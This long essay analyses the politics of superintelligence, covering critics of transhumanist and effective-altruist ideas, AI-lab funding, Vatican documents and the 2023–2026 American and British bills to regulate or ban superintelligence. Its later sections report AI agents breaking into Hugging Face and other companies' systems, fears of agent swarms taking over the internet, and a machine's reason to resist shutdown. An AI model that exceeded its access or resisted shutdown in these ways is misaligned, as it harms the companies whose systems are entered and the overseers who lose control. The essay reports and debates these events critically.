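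James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, gives a different history of superintelligence, one without eugenics, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published by the magazine Noema in December 2025. He begins with the nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, who treated intelligence as calculation, and continues through Turing and Good to Yudkowsky. He writes that Bostrom then "laundered existential risk into respectable discourse" and that effective altruists provided the money and the jobs.

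O'Sullivan thinks the idea spread because it was profitable. A company that says it is building humanity's last invention can attract billions of dollars before it makes money, and can tell governments that slowing it down would let a less careful rival finish first. Meanwhile, handheld devices direct warehouse workers' every movement, and poorly paid people look at images of child abuse so that software can learn to filter such images. He concedes that Yudkowsky's circle clarified questions about control that were later useful in policy.

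He supports his view with Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023. The board said it could not rely on Altman to be candid. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity; it was about profit". The staff may have had other reasons, including loyalty and a belief that the board had acted badly. But if O'Sullivan is right, the episode counts against the view of Gebru and Torres, because an ideology that gives way whenever it threatens an investment can hardly be what drives the race.

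Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy, is the most alarmed of the three. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult* (2026), she links what she calls the AI cult to the Dark Enlightenment, a loose movement of writers who want to replace democracy with something closer to company management. She calls the combination technofascism. Her main example is Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 partly on the promise of AGI. She says she used to think these ideas were too absurd to argue with, but changed her mind in 2025 because "the kooks are now in power". Fukuyama had also warned against dismissing transhumanists as a cult.

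Maréchal groups together beliefs that need separate evidence. She describes the machines as sentient and all-powerful, though most arguments about their danger don't depend on either trait. She also says that the expectation of great changes to work and the economy is rooted in the cult's beliefs, but economists who have never heard of the Extropians can reach that conclusion by observing what AI does.

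### Who knew whom, and who paid

Some of the links are beyond dispute. The Extropians' mailing list brought Yudkowsky and Bostrom together in the 1990s. Ben Goertzel did much to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" and later wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term to him, co-founded DeepMind. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

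Effective altruists also funded AI labs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main channel for the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, granted OpenAI $30 million. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who had long funded research on existential risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses invested about $500 million in Anthropic, before their collapse exposed his fraud. The billionaire investor Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, though he may have been joking at the critics' expense.

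The total is much less certain. In Jaiswal's summary, eight current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Known gifts to AI safety and related causes come to far less. Reaching tens of billions probably requires counting investments in AI companies, and an investment alone doesn't show whether the investor hopes to become posthuman or just to make money.

A small group of people, many of them transhumanists, helped to start at least two of the leading AI companies and gave the goal its name. It is less clear that they drive the race today. Google and Microsoft had commercial reasons to pursue AI once neural networks began to work, and governments had military ones. Chinese companies have also joined the race, with no obvious influence from the Extropians. If every transhumanist had stayed out of AI after 2000, the race would probably have started later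 and under another name, but it is hard to believe that it would never have started.

Altman's remark suggests that Yudkowsky sped up AGI partly by warning about it, a point the critics seldom emphasise. Some of the people he persuaded that AGI would be powerful decided to build it first.

### The eugenic ancestry

Julian Huxley was a eugenicist, as was Haldane in his own way. But Ettinger seems to have revived "transhuman" without drawing on Huxley, so the shared word is weak evidence for the claim that eugenicists first developed modern transhumanism. Some other movements in the bundle have separate origins. Effective altruists usually trace theirs to Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine in Bengal, which argued that people in rich countries must give far more to save strangers.

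The fear of machine rule is older than eugenics. Butler's letter appeared in June 1863, two years before Galton's first article on inherited talent and twenty before he coined the word "eugenics". Norbert Wiener worried in 1960 about machines that would pursue the wrong purpose, and he wasn't trying to improve the human stock. These cases show that fear of superintelligence didn't have to come from eugenics. They don't refute Gebru and Torres, who mainly explain why people want AGI.

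The evidence on present attitudes includes an ugly 1996 email in which Nick Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, told the Extropians that black people were less intelligent. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* describes how Torres found it. Bostrom apologised for the email in January 2023. His book *Superintelligence* also discusses selecting embryos for intelligence, which is eugenics in the broad sense that Gebru and Torres use, though parents would make the choice.

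Defenders usually reply that the old eugenics was wrong because it was coercive and racist, and that modern enhancement would be a private choice. That is an important moral difference, since American authorities sterilised people by force. But it doesn't fully answer Fukuyama, who worried about the combined effects of free choices, and it doesn't show that prejudice has disappeared. Gebru and Torres say that discriminatory attitudes are "pervasive" in these movements, but quotations from prominent members can't show how common such attitudes are. That would require a survey comparing members with similar people outside the movements.

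### One ideology with opposite policies

Yudkowsky wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Andreessen thinks slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Gebru and Torres put both in the TESCREAL bundle, their term for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism.

Brennan, who writes about effective altruism from the inside, grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen have a good deal in common. Both think that human minds aren't unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant because both accept elections and free speech. An account of these shared assumptions is useful to an outsider who has just come across either man.

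The comparison also shows the limits of the label. If the same premises are compatible with both banning superintelligence and building it as fast as possible, they don't explain why a particular person wants either. Similarly, knowing that both parties believe in democracy doesn't help predict a vote on taxes. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), itself a critical study of AI executives, finds that longtermism can either motivate warnings about existential risk or make AGI seem necessary for humanity's future.

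People also accept one part of the bundle without the rest. Brennan knows effective altruists who worry about AI but have no wish to live forever or settle other planets, and others who work on engineered pandemics while paying for malaria nets. They talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow a chain of plausible arguments to a monstrous conclusion. Brennan admits that they find it hard to explain why they stop at one point in the chain and not the next. Torres rejects the whole bundle but also favours a moratorium on AI research, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is.

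James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and the researcher Eli Sennesh call the theory a conspiracy theory in an essay they discussed on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They also say that the critics ignore the progressive wing of each of these philosophies. That complaint is reasonable, but the conspiracy charge is unfair to Gebru and Torres. Most of the connections are public, and observing that people who share ideas also share friends and funders isn't a conspiracy theory. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes "overlapping communities", which fits the evidence better than "conspiracy" or "ideology".

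### Does it matter where an idea came from?

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of the reasons for it. In *Against TESCREALISM*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog accuses Torres of this fallacy and points out that by the same reasoning, anyone whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be a eugenicist. Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", also devised the statistical idea of correlation while studying heredity, yet researchers who despise his politics rightly use correlations every day.

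The 2024 paper is more careful than this accusation suggests. Gebru and Torres first argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system, and then ask why so many people want to build one anyway. They use the history to explain a goal that they have already given a reason to reject, which isn't a fallacy. It would be a fallacy to conclude that superintelligence can't be dangerous because transhumanists were the first to argue at length that it could be. Bostrom's point that a machine has reason to prevent its own shutdown is correct or incorrect regardless of what he wrote in 1996.

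Where a belief comes from matters when people are relying on somebody's word for it. Suppose four in five members of a community would warn of extinction if the danger were real, and only one in five if it weren't. A member's warning then multiplies the odds of danger by four, so a listener who put the chance of danger at 10 per cent should move to about 31 per cent. But if the members all grew up on the same books and four in five would give the warning either way, the warning carries no information and the listener should stay at 10 per cent. Critics would need evidence that the danger is unreal to justify lowering the estimate to zero.

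The charge affects some parts of the case for AI risk much more than others. Bostrom's 2002 estimate of the chance of existential disaster was a personal judgement, so it is fair to ask what shaped it. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is an event, and it is just as worrying whatever the ideology of the people who predicted it. O'Sullivan reasonably notes that since the 1950s experts have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. But those premature forecasts don't show that the next one is premature too, especially now that people can measure how much research AI systems are doing.

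*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' complaints about utopia and apocalypse to arguments among Christian theologians in the early and middle twentieth century. If that history is right, it helps explain the critics' vocabulary, but it has no bearing on whether their claims about warehouse workers and untested systems are true.

### Priorities and blind spots

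A better reply for the critics is that a movement's origins explain what its members study and overlook. *Views on AI aren't binary* quotes critics who say that rich people worry about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else" suffers it first. Rich people will almost certainly not be wrongly arrested after a face-recognition error or lose a benefit to a faulty program.

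Bostrom's definition of existential risk clearly reflects the field's transhumanist origins, since it counts a peaceful world that never becomes posthuman as a disaster. A field started by a different group, such as trade unionists or nurses, would probably not have included that outcome, and might have given more attention to who owns the machines. Similarly, a researcher who asks how to make a superintelligence share human values may forget to ask whether anyone outside the company had a say in building it.

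None of this establishes how large the risk of extinction is, but it gives governments a reason to hear from people outside the movement before deciding what to fund. O'Sullivan goes further and says worry about future systems has already distorted the rules. His American example is Biden's 2023 order, which he says placed its most forceful duties on developers of very large models and required them to show that the models stayed within safety limits. In fact, the order only required them to report their tests. It also dealt with civil rights and labour, as he acknowledges.

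Brennan thinks the quarrel is mostly about facts. Whether a person cares more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause human extinction within thirty years, whatever they think about future generations. Longtermists might even be expected to care more about the climate than other people do. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that climate change leads to human extinction at about one in a thousand. Brennan says this risk would make a temporary ban on aeroplanes worth serious thought for anyone who took the far future as seriously as longtermists do. Longtermists don't campaign for such a ban, because they think other dangers are greater.

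That is mostly right, though Brennan understates the role of values. Two people who agree that a project carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction may disagree about whether to go ahead if one of them thinks it will also lead to trillions of happy posthumans. The critics also have blind spots. Someone who has decided that talk of superintelligence is a billionaires' religion has little reason to look at new evidence about what AI systems do.

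### The Catholic Church as a test

If worry about uncontrolled AI depended on transhumanism, people who reject transhumanism would have no reason to worry. The Catholic Church is a good test of this because it has over a billion members and an old, detailed view of what a human being is, and it does not want humans to become posthuman.

In March 2026 the Vatican published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, a long study by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrine office. They worked on the text from 2022 to 2025 and approved it unanimously, and Pope Leo XIV approved its publication. The theologians say that human beings are the only creatures on earth who know they are finite, and must decide what to do about it. They can treat their limits as all there is, escape into a false infinity, come to terms with their limits, or live with the tension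 in the hope of a fulfilment that comes as a gift. The theologians recommend the last.

They then distinguish two movements that people often confuse.

| | Transhumanism | Posthumanism "in the strict sense" |
|---|---|---|
| What its supporters want or believe | To use science to overcome ageing and even death, and to redesign human beings | That no fixed human form deserves to be preserved |
| Place of human beings | At the centre | No longer at the centre; the line between human and machine becomes fluid |
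| What the theologians object to | A presumption "both naive and arrogant" | An escapism that begins by devaluing the human |

In the theologians' view, transhumanists expect too much of human power, while posthumanists have too low an opinion of human beings. Posthumanism here means a school of thought, not the posthuman beings that transhumanists hope to become. The theologians also reject any solution that involves the "substitution or suppression of the human", which would rule out Moravec's machine heirs. Critics of the TESCREAL label had asked for this kind of careful distinction between doctrines.

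Leo himself took up the subject in an encyclical, a far more authoritative document than a commission's study. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed it on 15 May, 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers, and it appeared on 25 May. A passage headed "Underlying narratives: transhumanism and posthumanism" names the two separately, as the theologians had, and he rejects transhumanism. The heading suggests that Leo, like Gebru and Torres, thinks such ideas underlie how people talk about technology.

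Yet in paragraphs 106, 107 and 110 he also asks for a slower pace at times and says technology must not be allowed to dominate humanity. He can't have reached these views by hoping for a posthuman future or by counting trillions of possible lives in space. National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* observes that he begins with human dignity, justice and fraternity rather than with Christ, so that people who don't share his faith can follow the argument.

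The test has limits. Being dominated by technology may mean living under the control of companies and their software, as O'Sullivan's warehouse workers already do, so Pope Leo doesn't necessarily support Yudkowsky's forecast that a superintelligence will kill everyone. Leo might also have taken up the subject partly because transhumanists had spent twenty years making it famous.

But the Church also had its own reasons to want a slower pace. In 2015 Pope Francis's *Laudato si'*, an encyclical mainly about the environment, had already called for people to slow down and criticised the habit of treating every problem as a technical one. Leo's request to slow down therefore cannot be dismissed just by linking it to transhumanism.

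## The superintelligence debate in Washington and London, 2023 to 2026

Politicians in Washington and London had been arguing for three years about whether to slow AI development when Pope Leo asked for a slower pace in May 2026. At the start, few of them took the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. By the autumn of 2026, two American legislators wanted prison sentences for anyone who built a superintelligence, and the president had told his officials to call every kind of AI "superintelligence".

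### Two warnings and a summit

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", a question close to one Butler had asked in 1863. Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, both signed it. No leading company paused, and Musk set up his own AI company that month.

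Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. A week later he wrote in *Time* that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, the likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The next day a Fox News reporter read those words aloud at a White House briefing. People laughed, and the press secretary complimented him on his delivery.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The warning was harder to laugh at because Hinton and Bengio signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It proposed no policy, so both people who wanted a ban and people who were building AI could sign it.

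Senators were still getting used to the idea that AI might threaten human existence. When Altman testified on 16 May, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. In July Blumenthal's subcommittee, whose senior Republican was Josh Hawley, heard from Bengio, Stuart Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

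Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, moved faster. He chose Ian Hogarth to lead a government taskforce. Hogarth was an investor who had just published an essay against the race to "God-like AI". In an October speech, Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what people called "super intelligence", but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. On 1 and 2 November he held a summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on research but did not commit to slowing AI development.

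After the summit, Musk told Sunak on stage that humanoid robots would need an off switch because they could chase a person anywhere. The declaration does not mention robots. Researchers and company heads prompted both its concern about losing control of AI and the main practical result, a British institute that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

Opponents of caution also used fiction. In October 2023, the month of Biden's order on AI, Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) observes that Andreessen associates people who urge caution with Frankenstein and the Terminator. Andreessen's side gained ground when Trump returned to office. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute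 the AI Security Institute.

### From a study to a prohibition

On 29 September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill requiring developers to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department before release or pay $1 million a day. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), the department would also have to judge whether AI could reach "artificial superintelligence" and recommend ways to manage or prevent it, possibly including nationalisation. Blumenthal, who had once taken a remark about extinction to be about jobs, now wanted officials to study both. Hawley still promoted the bill mainly as a defence of American workers.

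On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and much stronger statement than its 2023 letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, once America's most senior military officer. Andrea Miotti, who runs the pro-ban campaign group ControlAI, cites these names in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* as evidence of growing political support.

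Bannon's signature counts against the charge that fear of superintelligence is a transhumanist belief, because his programme has a "transhumanism editor" whose job is to attack the movement. Someone who hopes for a posthuman future could also sign, since the prohibition would end once its conditions were met. The two would disagree only if scientists later announced that they could build a superintelligence safely.

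### Break-ins and a resignation

In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders's office gave the break-ins as the reason for the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

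Five days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports his claim that many executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but used milder words with the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe.

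Coxon's thread is good evidence of what AI researchers believe, especially since Hubinger confirmed it under his own name, but weaker evidence that they are right. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its rivals. He also said that current models could not cause extinction. He feared what would happen once systems improved themselves faster than people could supervise them, which is Good's intelligence explosion. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left before any of his shares vested, so he had less reason than most to exaggerate for money.

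Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed with him, according to Common Dreams, but none of them proposed stopping.

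Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes dozens of lawmakers promoting proposals within days of the resignation. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, explained the reaction by saying that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before, though the senators who listened to Bengio and Russell in 2023 had. Unlike Bengio and Russell, Coxon had just left one of the companies and had drawn over 125 million views.

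But work on the first bills had begun before he resigned, which limits how much he can have caused. Sanders and Casar had already announced their ban, and members of the House had introduced two narrower bills in July. The British bill to ban superintelligence reached Parliament on the day he resigned. He did bring the subject to voters and to politicians who had ignored it.

### The American bills

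Most of the proposals that Congress was considering in September would not ban anything.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits of AI developers and let the government suspend work that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers keep a way to shut their advanced systems down |
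| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Have the government's standards institute develop ways to find and control AI agents |
| Senate "duty of care" bill | John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Make developers liable if they fail to design against catastrophe, and let the government block unsafe models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new department has written rules |

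WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes most of these and notes that the House had only a week left to act before its midterm election break.

Sanders and Casar's bill has the heaviest penalties. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would be forcibly dissolved, a "corporate death penalty". A new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the government would seek agreements with other countries to prevent one from being built anywhere. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that one of them, Swante Scholz, said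 an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present path. It also describes the bill as unlikely to pass.

### London's bill

Labour MP Alex Sobel had been trying since before the break-ins to give ministers power over dangerous AI. In May 2026 he proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that eleven MPs supported it, including Conservatives and left-wing Labour members. The government rejected the idea.

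On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence in Britain and to monitor and restrict its "precursors", the resources that someone could use to develop it. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

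The bill was a private member's bill, which rarely becomes law without the government's help. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, which Parliament had set for 13 November. The headline's "Judgment Day" comes from *Terminator 2* or the Bible, but the article is a lawyers' briefing on parliamentary procedure.

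### Three meanings of one word

A ban needs a definition, and the governments and legislators involved chose very different ones.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's summary | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | It might cover systems that already exist |
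| Sobel's bill | AI that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get round the authorities | Officials must predict what a system could do to them |
| Trump's naming order | Everything that American law already calls AI | It covers spam filters |

None of these is what Bostrom meant by "superintelligence", a word he reserved for intellects far beyond ours. The first comes closest, but "matches or exceeds" would also cover a system that only matches people, or one that somebody could "easily" modify to do so. When Sanders and Casar presented the full bill on 23 September, they instead described superintelligence as AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. That definition makes the ban narrower, though a court would still have to decide how to count domains.

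Sobel's definition, which Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes, avoids that problem because it is about power, not intelligence. Oddly, a fairly stupid system with the right access to the electricity grid might qualify, while a brilliant one confined to a laboratory might not. That may suit a government worried about losing control, provided that the brilliant system stays confined.

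### Frankenstein, Terminators and Chinese robots

Politicians explained these proposals to voters by invoking familiar monsters. On 13 September Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told CNN, "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping; help us stop this." He was speaking the day after Amodei's essay appeared, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* (2026). Gallego wanted Congress to do more, and his comparison fits Mary Shelley's novel rather well. Near the end, Frankenstein finally tells a magistrate about the creature, and the magistrate doubts that anyone could catch it.

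Vance used the same image, according to Miotti, telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Miotti presents the remark as support for a ban, but it is conditional, and Vance could think that nobody is building such a thing. The remark does at least suggest that safety had become harder to avoid as a subject, since Vance had dismissed it in Paris.

Others used images of killer robots to dismiss the warnings. On 14 September, Trump dismissed as a hoax the idea that AI would wipe people out, with robots "marching into our Cities". Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’: Trump advocates for AI amid ‘doomsday’ warnings* reproduces the post, in which he was responding to a film scenario. Coxon had written about systems that hack, acquire money and improve themselves, and had not mentioned robots in the streets. Marching robots are easier to ridicule than the break-ins,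 which the companies had admitted.

In another post that day, Trump wrote that "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" pleased only China. He said that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president. RedState's *Trump* (2026) points to his administration's decision in June to block foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The decision shows that the government has such power, but the president can use it only against dangers he believes in.

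Trump also argued for suspicion by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could ruin them. Such calls could equally be a reason to listen, since people seldom exaggerate the dangers of their own product. The companies might gain if strict rules kept out smaller competitors, but that doesn't explain Coxon's position, because he gave up his shares.

Steven Greenhut uses the Terminator to argue against regulation in *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He is more worried than his headline suggests. He cites a British group's count of 1,664 incidents in 2026 in which people lost control of an AI system, and says its report reads like the scene before Skynet wakes up. But he argues that legislators who can barely reform the computers of California's motor vehicle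 department have no chance of controlling machines that their own makers don't understand. He adds that nobody in *Terminator* could pull the plug because a new system, Legion, soon replaced the old one, though Legion actually comes from *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019).

His doubts about officials' competence are reasonable, especially for detailed rules about how software should behave. But if nobody can control a technology, that is as much a reason to stop building it as to leave its builders alone. Officials would also need less skill to enforce a ban on very large training runs than to supervise finished systems, because they would only have to find the data centres.

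Journalists drew other conclusions from the same films. Cheng (2026), in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, says *Terminator 2* raised the threat of extinction in 1991, but argues that people should talk less about that threat and more about overseeing AI companies. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* opens with the *Terminator* films to introduce analysts who want the two countries to cooperate.

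### Whose killer robots?

Senator Ted Cruz used the image for the opposite purpose. If there were going to be killer robots, he said in September, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, made a similar argument, saying that rushing rules into law would lose the race to China.

The preference makes sense for the autonomous weapons that campaigners call killer robots, because their owners control them. It makes much less sense for the machines Coxon fears, because Americans gain nothing from building a superintelligence in California if its makers lose control of it. By using one phrase for both, Cruz shifted the debate from whether anyone can control the machines to which country should have them.

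The Singapore lecturer Alex Capri, whom CBS News quotes, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of the other. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous the machine is to its own builder. Suppose that China holds back and the United States considers building a superintelligence alone. If it keeps control it gains W, if it loses control it suffers a loss of C, and p is the chance of losing control. Building pays only if

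p < W / (W + C)

If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of losing control. Below that, each country would be tempted to cheat on an agreement, which makes the situation a true prisoner's dilemma. Above it, neither would want to build the machine even in secret, and the only difficulty would be convincing each other that both see the danger. Warnings about extinction therefore make an agreement easier if both governments believe them, but if only one does, it will hold back while the other will not.

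There were some signs that both might. President Xi Jinping warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" of AI, though his government, like Trump's, rejected calls to slow down. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, suggested the more modest course of each country reducing the risks for its own security whatever the other does.

Cruz's joke about killer robots is also a poor guide to his policy and may not match his vote. He called the warnings "scary stuff" on television the same week, and he is a sponsor of the Senate bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

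### An accord and a new name

On 29 September Trump invited technology executives to the White House. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with him. Under the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company should have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

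The accord's origin is clear from one clause, which says the controls should ensure that AI systems do not break into other computers unintentionally. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just done so. The rest resembles the way companies already check their accounts and does not depend on ideas from films about robots.

The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The White House announced it in a *Fact Sheet* (2026) as the start of an era. In the order, Trump justifies the change by saying that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined the older term. At the United Nations a week earlier, he had said that "artificial" made intelligence sound fake and that the new name "sounds much better". He said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage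 it, not rein it in." Common Dreams concluded that he did not know "superintelligence" already had a meaning.

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* presents the change of name as an attempt to improve AI's reputation, and cites a poll in which 71 per cent of Americans wanted stricter controls on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Bostrom had used the word for a machine that might end humanity, but officials must now use it even for software that sorts email. Whatever Trump intended, this makes the argument for a ban harder to explain, because a voter who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence could reasonably think he wants to ban all AI.

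So far the confusion is only about terminology. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the legal definition of AI stays the same until Congress changes it. But the executive order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of "super intelligence" for Congress to enact.

### Do stories limit what governments consider?

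Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that shared visions of the future, which scholars call sociotechnical imaginaries, narrow the choices governments consider. To test this, they read one manifesto from each of three camps.

| Camp | Text | Future it describes | What should be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | MIRI's *The Problem* | Misaligned superintelligence destroys humanity | Build a global "off switch" for AI development |
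| Acceleration | Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Technology and markets bring abundance | Keep regulators out of the way |
| Critics of present harms | *Research Philosophy* of DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute | AI deepens existing injustice | Let affected communities shape or refuse it |

They compared the texts on four points: the future each describes, its view of society, the role it gives to science, and how much people can still change. They found all three present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the one remedy on offer. They would prefer governments to record the harm AI actually does, try rules on a small scale and revise them.

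Three texts are a very small sample, and MIRI is among the most pessimistic groups in its camp. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that their study is a snapshot. They do not know whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and suggest interviews to find out. Their study therefore describes three stories but does not establish that any of them led a government to ignore an option.

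Their word "deterministic" also seems too strong for MIRI. Someone who warns that a car will hit a wall unless the driver brakes still thinks the driver has a choice. They treat the computing threshold in Biden's 2023 order as another sign of determinism, but officials may have chosen computing power simply because they could measure it.

Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested the theory and mostly counted against it. After weeks of headlines about extinction, members of Congress were considering a wider range of measures than before, including audits, liability, shutdown switches, ways to track AI agents, and a ban. This is consistent with experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which extinction headlines did not make people care less about present harms. Congress was also reacting to recorded incidents, much as Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend. They concede that the main weakness of this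 approach is that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors.

### What moved the legislators

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, set out her reasons to act in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026), an article for a local news site. She begins with the break-ins and the fear that AI could escape human control, then turns to chatbots that have encouraged children to kill themselves, imitations of musicians' voices, and the water and electricity that data centres use. She doesn't mention any films or philosophers. Two of the bills she promotes, on children's online safety and on faked voices and likenesses, had already passed their committees, so they were further along than any ban on superintelligence.

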